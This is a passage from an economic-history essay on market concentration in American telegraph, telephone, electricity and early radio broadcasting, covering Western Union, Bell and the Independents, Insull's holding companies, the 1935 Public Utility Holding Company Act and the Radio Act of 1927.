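The same table counts international and transit messages, which passed between the systems of different governments. None of these governments had to buy its neighbour's network to send a telegram abroad, because separate owners could exchange messages if they agreed on how to do it. The errors and delays of the 1850s therefore required some kind of coordination but not a single owner.

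### What ended Western Union's dominance

Two financiers showed that building a rival network was still possible after 1866. Jay Gould expanded a small company, the Atlantic and Pacific, along railroad land until Western Union bought it out in 1877, which gave him a large block of Western Union shares. In 1879 he started another competitor, and by early 1881 he controlled Western Union. John Mackay, who had made a fortune in silver mining, built a longer-lasting rival in the 1880s by buying bankrupt telegraph companies and joining them into the Postal Telegraph Company. It held between 10 and 20 per cent of the market at various times but never came close to displacing Western Union.

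The telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell patented in 1876, was the greater threat. According to a well-known story, which Nonnenmacher repeats, Bell offered Western Union the patent for $100,000 and the company declined, but the evidence is mixed. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder 2002) found that the papers of Bell's backer Gardiner Hubbard point to about a year of negotiations, but that the Western Union presidents' letterbooks contain no mention of any before February 1878.

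By 1879 Western Union had strong telephone patents of its own, and Bell's company was fighting it in court. Gould was setting up his second telegraph company that year, and he and Bell's managers could see the advantage of an alliance. Western Union settled. *Telephomania* (2014), an essay on the first city telephone companies, describes how the Boston investors who owned Bell's patents agreed with Western Union to divide the market for electrical communication, with Bell taking the telephone and Western Union keeping the telegraph.

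At first the telephone carried only local calls, so it took little business from the telegraph. Hochfelder argues that the division between telephone and telegraph failed because nothing could keep the Bell companies out of long-distance communication. They built long-distance lines through a subsidiary, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which became the parent of the Bell System in 1900. In 1909 AT&T bought 30 per cent of Western Union and controlled it until 1913. In 1930 it bought the company that made Western Union's teletype machines, and the following year it opened its own service for sending typed messages.

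In 1938 Western Union carried 64 per cent of American telegraph traffic, AT&T 18 per cent and Postal 15 per cent. The HHI was therefore

64² + 18² + 15² = 4,096 + 324 + 225 = 4,645

and whoever carried the remaining 3 per cent could have added at most 9 points. The index had fallen by almost half since 1866, with no breakup and very little regulation. A monopolist from a neighbouring industry had moved in. On the 1938 shares, the later merger of Western Union and Postal would have taken the index back up to about 6,565.

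By then it hardly mattered how concentrated the telegraph business was. In 1945, its busiest year, Americans sent 236 million telegrams. They also made 4.9 million long-distance telephone calls a day, or about 1.8 billion a year, and AT&T's revenue was ten times that of the telegraph companies. Prices between New York and Chicago followed more slowly:

| | Telegram | Three-minute call |
|---|---|---|
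| 1919 | $0.60 | $4.65 |
| 1950 | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| 1960 | $1.45 | $1.45 |
| 1970 | $2.25 | $1.05 |

A call on this route did not become as cheap as a telegram until about 1960, more than eighty years after Bell's patent. When the telephone did displace Western Union, it was no more open than the telegraph had been. Decherney and colleagues cite this as evidence against Wu's Cycle, in which an open period separates one closed system from the next.

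### Bell and the Independents

The open period in telephony began in 1894, when Bell's original patents expired and his company could no longer shut out competitors by law. The company had concentrated on business customers in large cities and on lines between them, and paid little attention to farms, small towns and suburbs. Thousands of new companies, known as the Independents, started there. Annual growth in telephone connections rose from 6 per cent to 20 per cent. By 1902 more than half of the cities with over 5,000 people had competing telephone companies, and by 1907 the Independents had about half of the country's telephones.

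Telephone companies today link their networks so that the customers of one can call the customers of another, a practice called interconnection. In the early 1900s the Bell company and its rival in the same town usually did not link theirs, so a shopkeeper who wanted to hear from everyone had to pay for two telephones, an arrangement that people called dual service. Others borrowed a telephone on the other network from a drugstore or saloon, which kept one to attract customers.

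Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, argues that the companies' refusal to connect their networks made the telephone spread faster. Because a company could not offer its subscribers calls to the other network, it had to sign up more people and reach more places itself. Mueller also says this rivalry did more than the later monopoly to build a nationwide network. Janson and Yoo add that a customer who took both services could usually reach five to ten times as many people as before, for less than Bell had charged for one telephone during its earlier monopoly.

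Wu presents the Independents as believers in a cheaper, more common and more open telephone. Decherney and colleagues think this description fits only some of them. Farmers' cooperatives wanted a line to their district as soon as possible and were willing to deal with Bell. The larger Independents, backed by merchants and bankers, hoped to replace Bell as the monopolist and strongly opposed laws that would have forced them to connect with Bell.

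### Was the telephone a natural monopoly?

Many economists have thought that the telephone was bound to end up with one company because it was a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Duplicate wires and switches look wasteful. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) follows this view and says that each area "gravitated toward a single network".

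For the years when the monopoly returned, Janson and Yoo found little support for the idea that larger telephone companies had lower costs per telephone. An operator at a manual switchboard could reach only about 10,000 lines, so a company in a growing city had to open more exchanges and join them with expensive cables. Nathan Kingsbury, a vice-president of AT&T, told Congress in 1919 that profit per telephone fell as the number of telephones rose. Government figures for 1916 also show higher costs per telephone at larger companies. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a telephone in a big city reached more people and was a better product. But AT&T did not begin to install automatic switches, which removed the operator's limit, until the 1920s, when the industry was already closing to competition.

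The other explanation is network effects, meaning that a telephone becomes more useful as more people join the same network. These favour the larger company, but customers cared about how large it was locally. In 1900 some 97 per cent of telephone business was local calls, and most of the rest did not go far. In Muncie, Indiana, a Bell subscriber could call Chicago, New York or Boston, while the Independent's subscribers could call towns ten and twenty miles away, which many people in Muncie had more use for. Independents were larger than Bell in much of the Midwest, so network effects should have worked against Bell there.

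Bell's conduct is another explanation. *Preying for Monopoly?* (Weiman and Levin, 1994) studies Southern Bell between 1894 and 1912. When a competitor entered a town, the company cut its prices below cost so that the newcomer, even if it survived, would lack the cash to expand. Southern Bell also built long-distance lines before there was demand for them, which isolated the Independents in smaller towns and pushed them into joining on its terms. If the South was typical, some Independents had little bargaining power by the time Bell offered to buy them.

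### The Kingsbury Commitment

J. P. Morgan's banking interests took control of AT&T in 1907 and made Theodore Vail its president. Vail stopped trying to outbuild the Independents, a strategy that had reduced the company's profits and share price. He offered to buy companies that competed with Bell. If they refused, he offered to withdraw from their territory and connect them to Bell's long-distance lines, provided they agreed not to expand. He also dropped AT&T's opposition to government regulation of its rates. His slogan was "one system, one policy, universal service". Mueller points out that "universal service" then meant a single system in which any subscriber could call any other, not a telephone in every home.

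Independents complained to the Justice Department, and in December 1913 AT&T settled. In a letter known as the Kingsbury Commitment, the company promised to sell its stake in Western Union, let Independents use its long-distance network, and stop buying direct competitors. The Independents still had about 45 per cent of the country's telephones.

Wu sees this as the point when the government gave in. In his account, Vail used Morgan's money to buy up the Independents, and antitrust officials let him keep what he had bought in return for small concessions. A 1921 law then completed the process. This view is still common. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* also says that AT&T gave up very little. The company could keep all the telephone companies it had already bought and could still buy those it did not compete with.

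Decherney and colleagues reply that the promise worked for about three years. Bell's purchases of telephone lines dropped sharply after 1913 and stayed low until 1917. By then most people who wanted a telephone had one, so an Independent that wanted to grow had to take customers from Bell. Many Independents no longer wanted to compete. In 1915 they set up a committee to look into combining with Bell, and proposed that Bell could buy competing companies as long as it gave up an equal amount of territory or property elsewhere. The Justice Department accepted this in 1917.

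The department had been flexible about mergers even earlier. In September 1914 it let AT&T buy a competitor in Spokane, Washington, and said the settlement did not stop a town from choosing a single telephone system. Customers tired of paying for two telephones often wanted a single system. The federal government's power over mergers between local companies was also doubtful, since it covered only interstate commerce.

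### The government takes over the wires

On 1 August 1918, during the First World War, the federal government took control of the telephone system. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, had been recommending government ownership since 1913 and wanted a single national network like the post office. He told companies to go ahead with mergers they had already planned and to draw up plans for others wherever the public wanted them and the terms were fair. He appointed Kingsbury and the president of an Independent to arrange them. In a year he approved 34 mergers of competing companies.

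Under government control, the telephone companies' managers kept running the system, and the government guaranteed AT&T's dividend of eight dollars a share. Vail had expected Burleson to dismiss him but became his trusted adviser. Burleson then raised rates, which made government control so unpopular that Congress returned the wires to their owners at the end of July 1919. Two years later the Willis-Graham Act exempted telephone mergers from the antitrust laws. A congressman told the House that the Independents had asked for the exemption because some of them would go bankrupt if they could not sell or merge.

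By 1934 the Bell System had 80 per cent of the market. Decherney and colleagues, and Janson and Yoo, argue persuasively that the government stopped Vail's purchases for three years while the Independents wanted it to, and that the purchases resumed once the Independents had changed their minds. This is hard to reconcile with a story in which a mogul simply defeats weak regulators. Christopher Yoo co-wrote both articles, so they are less independent of each other than two sources would normally be.

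The argument that federal control was a major cause is weaker. Bell had started buying again in 1917, the year before Burleson took over. In no year from 1912 to 1921 did it buy more than about 175,000 lines, less than 2 per cent of the 9.5 million in the country in 1913, so even the wartime surge could have shifted national market shares only slightly. A large part of Bell's gain must have come after the 1921 Act, or from faster growth in its own territory. The consent of the Independents also explains less than it seems to. Independents that sold because they expected to go bankrupt did consent, but if Southern Bell's methods were common, Bell had helped to put them in that position.

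Wu is right that Vail wanted a monopoly and that the law eventually gave him one, but he leaves out how many other people had come to want the same thing. The law could instead have forced the competing companies to connect, so that customers could choose between companies and still call anyone from one telephone. Neither side wanted this. Bell preferred to buy its competitors or divide territory with them, and the larger Independents thought they could win without connecting.

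### The breakup of 1984

AT&T's next challengers wanted to sell products and services that complemented a local telephone line, such as equipment for the customer's end of the line and long-distance calls that started and finished on AT&T's local wires.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated AT&T, at first took the company's side. In 1955 it ruled against the maker of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing a call. A court reversed the decision the following year. In the 1970s the commission also sided with AT&T against MCI, which wanted to compete in long-distance calls, and the courts overturned its decisions in 1977 and 1978. A federal antitrust settlement in 1956 required AT&T to let other companies use patented inventions it had kept to itself. Brookings counts this requirement, along with equal access to telephone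 lines, among the decisions that later allowed the internet to develop.

The settlement that broke up AT&T in 1984 followed the same approach. AT&T kept its long-distance business but had to give up its local networks, because a company that owned both could make it hard for rival long-distance companies to reach their customers. Each of the seven new regional companies inherited a monopoly on local service in its own area. In 1987, the court overseeing the settlement called local service a natural monopoly.

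Wu counts both the period of the Independents and the breakup as openings of the telephone industry, but the Independents were Bell's horizontal rivals, while the breakup helped companies vertically related to it. In 1905, a family in a town with two telephone companies could leave Bell altogether. In 1985, a family could choose its long-distance company and buy its own telephone, but it had only one local company, and its choices depended on courts and regulators making that company treat outside companies fairly.

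Both kinds of opening helped customers. After the breakup, competition brought the price of long-distance calls down to a few cents a minute. The local monopoly lasted until customers had another way to make calls. By the end of 2008 there were more than 277 million mobile phone subscriptions in the United States, over twice the number of fixed lines, and about 29 million households made calls through cable companies and other internet providers. By then SBC, one of the seven regional companies, had bought its former parent and taken the AT&T name. This new AT&T could sell local service in only about half the country, and most of its customers there could choose a mobile or cable company instead.

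## Electricity: scale economies, holding companies and public power

An electric company could serve a town without connecting to anyone outside it, so it did not need the end-to-end mergers that joined the telegraph lines. Control of American electricity became concentrated because large power stations made current more cheaply than small ones, and because financiers in the 1910s and 1920s learned to control dozens of local companies with little of their own money. Cities, farmers and the federal government later took back part of the business. Independent companies have returned to generation since the 1980s, but the local wires remain a monopoly almost everywhere.

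### Small stations and private generators

Thomas Edison's company opened the Pearl Street station in Manhattan in September 1882. It had 59 customers and charged about 24 cents a kilowatt-hour. Edison's system sent direct current at low voltage and lost so much energy in the wires that a station could serve customers only within about a mile. By the end of the 1880s many American cities had several small stations, each supplying a few blocks.

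City councils decided who could string wires along the streets, and they often granted overlapping franchises. Chicago had about thirty electric companies in 1892. Bradley (1996), in *The Origins of Political Electricity*, says that 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity there in 1907. To enter the market, a new company often had to make a private arrangement with the councillors.

Customers could also generate their own power, and utilities did not displace them in the industry's first 25 years. A factory or hotel could run a generator in its basement and sell spare current to the neighbours. *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure* (McGuire and Granovetter, 1999) reports that such plants supplied 50 per cent of the country's electricity in 1889 and 58.5 per cent in 1907.

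### Insull's method

Samuel Insull came from England to be Edison's secretary and rose to run manufacturing and sales for Edison's equipment business. In 1892 he became president of Chicago Edison, then a minor supplier. Within a year he bought its two largest rivals (Cudahy and Henderson 2005, *From Insull to Enron*).

Insull saw that a power company's main problem was idle machinery. The company must own enough generators to meet the day's highest demand, and it pays for them whether they run or not. Suppose each kilowatt of capacity costs $1 a day in interest and other fixed costs. If customers use it only for three hours of evening lighting, the fixed cost is 33 cents per kilowatt-hour. If they use it for twelve hours, the fixed cost falls to about 8 cents. Fuel is extra in both cases. Engineers measure how fully capacity is used by the load factor, which is average demand divided by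 peak demand. It is 3/24, or 12.5 per cent, for the lighting customers and 50 per cent for the twelve-hour customers.

A company can raise its load factor by finding customers who need power at different hours. Suppose a street of shops needs 1,000 kilowatts at six in the evening and 200 in the morning, while a factory needs 1,000 in the morning and 200 at six. With separate plants, they would need 2,000 kilowatts of generators between them, but one company can supply both with 1,200. It can therefore undercut the factory's private plant even if its machines are no better, and every new kind of customer increases its advantage.

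In 1894, on a visit to Brighton, Insull learned of a meter that recorded a customer's peak demand as well as total use. He began charging for both, so customers with steady demand paid low prices. He then pursued the street railways, which used three times as much power as all of Chicago Edison's other customers and generated most of it themselves. In 1902 he signed up the Lake Street elevated line at a very low rate, and by 1908 streetcars and elevated trains made up two-thirds of his load.

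The machines also improved. Insull's Harrison Street station, the largest in the world when it opened in 1894, had a capacity of 16,400 kilowatts. By 1911 his Fisk Street station had ten turbines of 12,000 kilowatts each. Alternating current could be sent at high voltage with much smaller losses, so one large station could supply a whole city through local substations. Nationally, the heat needed to generate a kilowatt-hour fell 78 per cent between 1902 and 1932. Chicago Edison's price per kilowatt-hour dropped from 20 cents in 1892 to 10 cents in 1897, and its successor charged 2.5 cents by 1909.

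Insull relied on exclusive supply rights as well as low costs. In the late 1890s Chicago politicians tried to make him pay to keep a competitor out. When he refused, the council gave a fifty-year franchise to a shell company, Commonwealth Electric. Its backers then discovered that Insull had quietly bought the exclusive right to purchase equipment from every American manufacturer. Commonwealth could not obtain a generator without his consent, and four months later he bought the company for $50,000. He merged it with Chicago Edison in 1907 to form Commonwealth Edison, with a franchise that ran until 1947. Like the telegraph companies' exclusive contracts, Insull's equipment rights would have shut out even a more efficient newcomer.

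### Why the states created regulated monopolies

In June 1898 Insull told the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, that competition "frightens the investor" and so raises the cost of capital. He proposed that each company should have an exclusive territory, that a public body should set its prices at cost plus a reasonable profit, and that the public should keep the right to buy the plant at fair value. Most of his colleagues preferred to keep dealing with city councils. In 1907 the association adopted his view, and New York and Wisconsin set up commissions with power over electric companies. By Bradley's count, 33 states had such a commission by 1915.

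Supporters of the commissions presented them as protection for customers who faced a natural monopoly, but Bradley, a free-market critic of utility regulation, concludes that they rescued established companies from competition. If protecting customers had been the main motive, the states with the highest prices should have regulated first. Bradley cites the economist Gregg Jarrell, who found that in 1912 utilities in the states that regulated early charged 46 per cent less than those in the states that regulated late, and earned 38 per cent less gross profit. By 1917 prices and profits in the early states had risen.

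He says that only five states regulated electricity in 1912, but his table lists 18 commissions by the end of that year, so it is hard to tell which states the comparison treats as unregulated. The national average prices he quotes fell by 14 per cent between 1907 and 1912 and by 21 per cent over the next five years, as commissions spread. Growing sales to factories, which paid less per unit, probably explain part of that fall. Even so, most companies did not stop cutting prices once they had a commission to protect them.

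Another explanation is that investors needed protection. A company cannot move its cables once it has laid them, so a council could make new demands each time a franchise came up for renewal. Insull had watched this happen to Charles Yerkes, who owned much of Chicago's streetcar system under franchises that lasted no more than twenty years. Yerkes could not sell long-term bonds because nobody knew whether he would still have a business when they fell due. A secure territory made borrowing cheaper, and a commission that set prices by cost could pass some of the saving on to customers.

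The threat of city ownership probably mattered most to the timing of regulation. American cities owned 728 electric utilities in 1900 and 1,534 in 1910. Insull's colleagues had rejected regulation when they worried mainly about competition, but they accepted it once hundreds of towns were building their own plants. Between 1905 and 1907, the National Civic Federation, a body of business, labour and academic leaders, produced an influential report on public and private ownership. McGuire and Granovetter studied the private papers behind it and argue that utility executives used their friendships and money to steer the report towards regulated private monopoly, at the expense of city-owned utilities and factories that sold spare power. John Commons, an economist who worked on the report, drafted the Wisconsin law that other states copied.

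None of this settles whether electricity was a natural monopoly. Bradley asks why Insull needed the law to keep competitors out if one company could serve a city more cheaply than several. The answer is that once two companies have each strung wires down a street, either will cut its price almost to the cost of fuel before it gives up a customer, so neither can recover what it spent on wires. Investors who expect this will demand a higher return or refuse to invest. The larger problem with the debate is that exclusive franchises ended the competition before anyone could see how it would have turned out. By 1925, 341 cities with 20,000 or more people each had a single private electric company, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Before Electric Industry Consolidation* (2016). Either the lower costs of a single supplier or the new laws would have produced that result.

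### The holding-company pyramid

A holding company owns shares in other companies. Suppose that a group of local power companies has $100 million of plant, half of it paid for with bonds and half with voting shares. A holding company can control the group by buying half the voting shares for $25 million. If it also raises that money half from bonds and half from voting shares, anyone who buys half of its voting shares, for $6.25 million, controls the whole group. Adding another holding company on top, financed the same way, lowers the price of control to about $1.6 million.

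The borrowing magnifies both gains and losses. If the bonds pay 5 per cent, the local companies earn $7 million, and every company pays out all its profit, shareholders in the top company earn 21 per cent a year. If the local companies' earnings fell by 40 per cent, they could still pay their own bondholders in full, but the top company's profit that year would not cover the interest on its bonds.

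Insull set up his main holding company, Middle West Utilities, in 1912, and by the 1920s it operated in more than thirty states. Cudahy and Henderson report that he controlled over half a billion dollars of assets with less than $30 million, but note that sources differ widely. Another estimate in their article is $3 billion of assets and $150 million of personal wealth. On either estimate, his own stake was around 5 per cent of the assets.

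In 1940 James Bonbright, a professor who studied holding companies, listed three advantages they had: they borrowed on better terms than a small-town utility could, planned networks across town boundaries, and employed engineers whom no single small company could afford. He thought their financial practices had nearly cancelled out these advantages. Parent companies charged the local ones inflated fees for engineering, fuel and billing, which the local companies passed on to customers because state commissions let them charge for their costs. According to *Electricity Restructuring Background* (Abel 1999), a report for Congress, some holding-company pyramids had as many as ten layers, and state commissions lacked the power to control companies spread over many states. Insull also had political influence in Illinois, where in 1926 he gave $125,000 to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, the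 chairman of the commission that regulated his companies there.

Insull's empire collapsed in late 1931 and early 1932, when it had 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders. By 1946 investors had lost $638 million, or 24 per cent of their holdings in Insull securities, almost all of it in the holding companies and investment trusts. The group's local power companies kept running. Insull faced criminal charges, but juries acquitted him.

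### How concentrated was it?

Histories of the period quote several figures for the industry's concentration, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Companies | Date | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 largest groups | 1932 | 45% | All US generation |
| 8 largest holding companies | 1932 | 73% | The investor-owned industry |
| 16 largest holding companies | Late 1920s | Over 75% | All US generation |
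| 40 largest holding companies | 1931 | 89% | All US power output |

The 45 per cent figure comes from Abel. The Federal Trade Commission gave almost the same figure for 1929, but as a share of what private companies generated. The two measures differ little, because private companies produced about 94 per cent of the country's electricity in 1932. As a share of all generation, the eight largest holding companies would have had about 69 per cent. These figures measure control, so they include the whole output of a local company even where the holding company owned only part of the shares.

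The industry was less concentrated nationally than the telegraph had been. If the three largest groups had 15 per cent each, they would add 675 points to the HHI. The other large companies would add fewer than 100 if they were about the same size as one another, so the total would be below the 1,000 points of ten equal firms. But as with local telephone calls, national concentration mattered little to customers, because a household in a town with one supplier faced a monopoly whether that supplier belonged to Insull or to a local family.

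Meanwhile, electricity became much cheaper and more common. The average household price fell from just under 17 cents a kilowatt-hour around 1900 to 5.6 cents in 1932, and the share of homes using electricity rose from 8 per cent in 1907 to 67 per cent. Prices began falling long before the holding companies grew large, so the companies were only partly responsible. In the 1920s the industry succeeded in making electricity affordable, but it was hard for new companies to enter.

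### Cities sell their power stations

City ownership, which had alarmed the industry in 1907, kept spreading until 1923, when the number of municipal utilities peaked at 3,083, most of them in small towns. In 1922 they served 13 per cent of the population with about 5 per cent of the country's electrical plant. By 1931 cities had sold or shut down 1,210 of them.

Improvements in generation and transmission had made small plants uneconomical, as *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017* (2019), from the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA), explains. The holding companies were also eager buyers and often paid too much. The law forbade some cities to link their systems with neighbouring ones, so they could not share generators and balance their customers' demand as Insull did. Other cities kept their wires but stopped generating power. Fewer than one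 in ten municipal utilities bought their electricity from a private company in 1909, but more than a third did by 1923.

The sales do not prove that cities ran their plants badly. Bradley cites a 1932 study that found municipal rates were higher than private ones after adjusting for the taxes that cities did not pay. He also cites William Hausman and John Neufeld, who found that municipal companies were more productive before state price regulation began, though he doubts their explanation. Such comparisons are difficult because municipal and private companies seldom served similar places.

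### The 1935 Act and the "death sentence"

Franklin Roosevelt made the holding companies a target of his 1932 presidential campaign. In 1935 he signed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which required them to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and get its approval before issuing securities. The act's harshest clause, which the industry named the "death sentence", limited each holding company to a single, geographically connected system and abolished those more than two levels above the companies that sold the power. The House of Representatives removed the clause under industry pressure, but it survived because investigators discovered that the holding companies were paying for their lobbying with money from the local utilities, which could pass their costs on to customers.

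The companies fought the Act in the courts, so its effects came slowly. The SEC began proceedings against the largest groups in 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the death sentence in 1946, and most companies had complied by the early 1950s. Of the 2,419 companies that came under the SEC's authority between 1938 and 1962, 928 were subject to divestiture. The three largest groups broke up into about 45 regional, state or local companies.

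Pérez-González (2014), in *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance*, measured the change in ownership and tested whether it improved firm performance. In 1935, 86 per cent of operating companies belonged to a holding company, and by 1955 only 40.8 per cent did. He used geography to separate the effect of independence from the qualities of the companies that became independent. The law forced holding companies to give up scattered properties, however well those properties were doing, and companies in widely scattered groups were about three times as likely to become independent as those in compact groups.

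He followed 291 companies from 1937 to 1960. Those that became independent were more productive, lost less energy on the way to customers and made more profit. They did not charge more, and in some of his comparisons they charged less. He assumes that distance from the parent affected a company only by making it more likely to leave the group. That may not be quite true, because distant companies could have been in parts of the country that grew faster after the war. Still, his results at least count against the industry's prediction that breaking up the groups would ruin it.

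The Act reversed the national concentration of control but left local monopolies in place. A customer whose utility left the Insull group still had only one supplier, though that supplier had a simpler owner and its regulatory commission could examine its accounts more easily. Congress repealed the Act in 2005. *PUHCA's Gone* (2006), a law journal article, said it was too early to tell whether a new wave of mergers would follow. By then the industry had been consolidating for about a decade, and by 2016 Public Utilities Fortnightly called the effect on the number and size of companies extraordinary.

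### Dams and farm cooperatives

In 1932 more than 80 per cent of homes in towns and cities had electricity, but only 11 per cent of farms did. Farms were far apart, so a mile of new line brought in much less money in rural areas than in a city. The federal government responded by producing power itself and by lending money to people who wanted to distribute electricity.

Hoover Dam began generating in 1936, and the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville project sold power from other federal dams. Cities and cooperatives had first claim on much of this power, at prices that only had to cover its cost. Federal and other public bodies built half of all new capacity from 1933 to 1941, and by then public power supplied 12 per cent of the country's electricity.

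The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 offered loans to organisations that would wire the countryside. Farmers formed customer-owned cooperatives to borrow the money and build the lines. The share of farms with electricity reached 35 per cent in 1941 and almost 80 per cent in 1950. Ownership was only part of the reason, because the cooperatives also had cheap loans, exemption from income tax and access to federal power. Private companies might have wired more farms on the same terms, but before 1936 they had not built the lines and state commissions had not required them to.

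### Independent generators since the 1980s

The technical reason for concentration in generation faded in the 1960s. The average size of fuel-burning power stations more than doubled between 1960 and 1970, but the heat needed for each kilowatt-hour fell by only about 3 per cent. Gas turbines later allowed small stations to compete with large ones. Laws in 1978 and 1992 let companies generate and sell power wholesale without the restrictions of the 1935 Act, and the 1978 law required utilities to buy power from some of these companies.

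Utilities produced 97 per cent of American electricity in 1979. The EIA's *Total Electric Power Industry Summary Statistics, 2025 and 2024* shows that their share had fallen to 52 per cent by 2025, when independent producers generated 44 per cent, or 1,967 of the country's 4,425 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Anyone with enough money can now build a solar farm and sell its output, but the power still has to reach customers over wires that another company owns. As with long-distance calls after the breakup of AT&T, competition returned to the part of the business where economies of scale had weakened. That competition depends on regulators keeping the wires available to everyone.

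The American Public Power Association (APPA), which represents community-owned utilities, gives the current mix of owners in its *2026 Public Power Statistical Report* (2026) and *Public Power Surveys*:

| Type of utility | Number | Share of customers | Share of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned | 174 | 66.2% | 34% |
| Publicly owned | 1,998 | 15.0% | 9% |
| Cooperative | 859 | 13.2% | 4% |

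Independent producers generate most of the remaining electricity. The remaining customers mostly buy from companies that resell power without owning the wires. The average investor-owned utility has about 646,000 customers, compared with about 12,700 for the average publicly owned one. Private companies therefore still dominate the business, although they make up only 5 per cent of the sellers.

In 2024 households paid an average of 16.8 cents a kilowatt-hour to investor-owned utilities, 14.3 cents to publicly owned ones and 13.5 cents to cooperatives. Public utilities and cooperatives pay less tax and have first claim on cheap federal hydroelectric power, so their lower prices do not necessarily mean that they are better managed. Some 48 million customers have a supplier with no shareholders to pay, more than a century after Insull and his colleagues set out to make private monopoly the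 rule.

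## Radio spectrum: from first come, first served to government licences

Radio stations need no wires, so they avoid the disputes over streets and rights of way that shaped the electric and telegraph companies. But two nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so there has to be a rule for who may transmit, where and when. In the United States, almost anyone could get a free licence in the early 1920s, but there were soon too many stations for the frequencies set aside for them. In 1927 Congress gave a federal commission the power to choose among applicants, partly because it feared that a few companies would control what the public heard. But in 1938, stations affiliated with the national networks had nearly all of the country's night-time broadcasting power. The government has since reopened parts of the spectrum by auctioning licences and by setting aside bands that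 need no licence.

### Why radio needs a rule

A transmitter sends out waves that oscillate at a set frequency, measured in kilohertz (thousands of cycles a second). A listener picks out a station by tuning a receiver to that station's frequency. But a broadcast spreads a little to each side of its frequency, and cheap receivers also let in stations on nearby frequencies. Stations in the same area must therefore leave a gap between their frequencies or broadcast at different hours. A distant station can use the same frequency if its signal is weak by the time it arrives.

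No precise line separates tolerable interference from the kind that regulators forbid. American rules prohibit "harmful interference", but *History of Harmful Interference* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) cites the complaint that the definitions are so general that every case needs its own interpretation.

The spacing between stations determines how many a city can hold. In 1927 the new commission decided that stations in the same city needed 50 kilohertz between them. The broadcast band ran from 550 to 1,500 kilohertz, so a city had room for

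(1,500 − 550) ÷ 50 + 1 = 20

stations broadcasting full time. Chicago had more than forty. Some of them had to share hours or close, unless the government widened the band.

### Ships, patents and the Navy

Before the First World War, companies used wireless mainly to send Morse code to and from ships. The Marconi companies hoped to control the business through patents, as Bell had controlled the telephone. But *From Free Privilege to Regulation* (Kruse, 2002) found that patent suits did not change the U.S. Navy's conduct. The De Forest company sold the Navy thousands of receivers of a type Reginald Fessenden had invented. The Navy encouraged the company to continue even after Fessenden won in court in 1905, and he never received payment.

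The first American radio laws, reprinted in Kahn's *Documents of American Broadcasting* (1984), dealt with safety at sea. The Wireless Ship Act of 1910 required large ocean-going passenger ships to carry radio and to exchange messages with stations that used other companies' systems. Congress thus required for wireless the kind of interconnection that Bell and its rivals were avoiding on land.

The Radio Act of 1912, passed four months after the *Titanic* sank, made it illegal to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Each licence specified the wavelengths and hours the station could use. But the Act listed no grounds on which the Secretary could refuse an applicant, because Congress was thinking of ships and did not foresee broadcasting.

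### Too many stations

In November 1920 the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse began regular broadcasts from KDKA in Pittsburgh to increase demand for its receivers. The United States had 28 broadcasting stations at the end of 1921 and 576 a year later. At first the Commerce Department put almost all of them on a single frequency, so they had to take turns.

Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, began to refuse new licences. In February 1923 a federal court ruled in a case brought by the Intercity Radio Company that he had no power to do so, although he could still choose each station's wavelength and hours. Hoover's department then opened about 70 channels, raised the number to 89 by 1924, and gave the clearest ones to larger broadcasters. Once the channels were full, it delayed new applications, and in 1925 it stopped granting them.

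*The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) describes the market that followed, in which the department would not issue new licences but let anyone who bought a station take over its licence. In 1924 the *Chicago Tribune* bought a station for $50,000. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence instead, and in January 1926 the department told it that no frequencies were left. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union put the price of buying one at $250,000. That September, AT&T sold a New York station to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) for $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency. Newcomers therefore needed the money to buy a station, although Congress had passed no law to keep them out.

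The arrangement collapsed in 1926. In April a federal court ruled, in a case against the Zenith company, that Hoover could not assign wavelengths or hours either. He did not appeal, and in July the acting attorney general agreed with the court. Stations could choose their own frequency, power and hours. By December about 75 new stations had started and about as many had changed frequency, and listeners complained of squeals and whistles.

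### A Chicago judge backs the first user

One of the stations that moved came within 40 kilohertz of WGN, the *Tribune*'s station, which sued in a state court. The newcomer argued that 40 kilohertz was enough and blamed any remaining noise on poor receivers. In November 1926 Judge Francis Wilson sided with WGN in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. He compared a frequency to a trade name, which a business can acquire by making it known to the public, and to rights over the water in a stream. The *Tribune* had spent money and time building an audience, and he held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right". He ordered the other station to stay at least 50 kilohertz away until a final hearing.

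If higher courts had followed Wilson, a frequency would have belonged to whoever used it first. This would have ended the interference, but a newcomer to a crowded city would have had to buy out an existing station. Lawmakers had to decide whether owners or a government agency would control access to the crowded part of the band, and free entry there would end either way.

### The Radio Act of February 1927

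In December 1926 both houses of Congress passed a resolution that required broadcasters to sign away any claim to own their frequencies. On 23 February 1927 the President signed the Radio Act, which created a Federal Radio Commission of five members, each from a different region. The commission could grant a licence if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Licences were free and expired after a short term.

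Other clauses dealt with political power. The Act barred foreign-controlled companies from holding licences, prohibited monopolies in radio, and prevented a company from combining radio and wire systems. Stations had to treat political candidates equally. In 1934 Congress re-enacted the law almost unchanged and transferred the commission's work to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took over telephone regulation.

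### Who kept a place on the air

In April 1927, in one of its first decisions, the commission chose not to widen the broadcast band. In July it declined to renew the licences of 83 stations. It generally favoured stations with long service, good equipment and plenty of money. It let some large stations transmit at 50,000 watts, ten times the previous limit, and often gave colleges and other non-profit broadcasters low power or a few hours a day.

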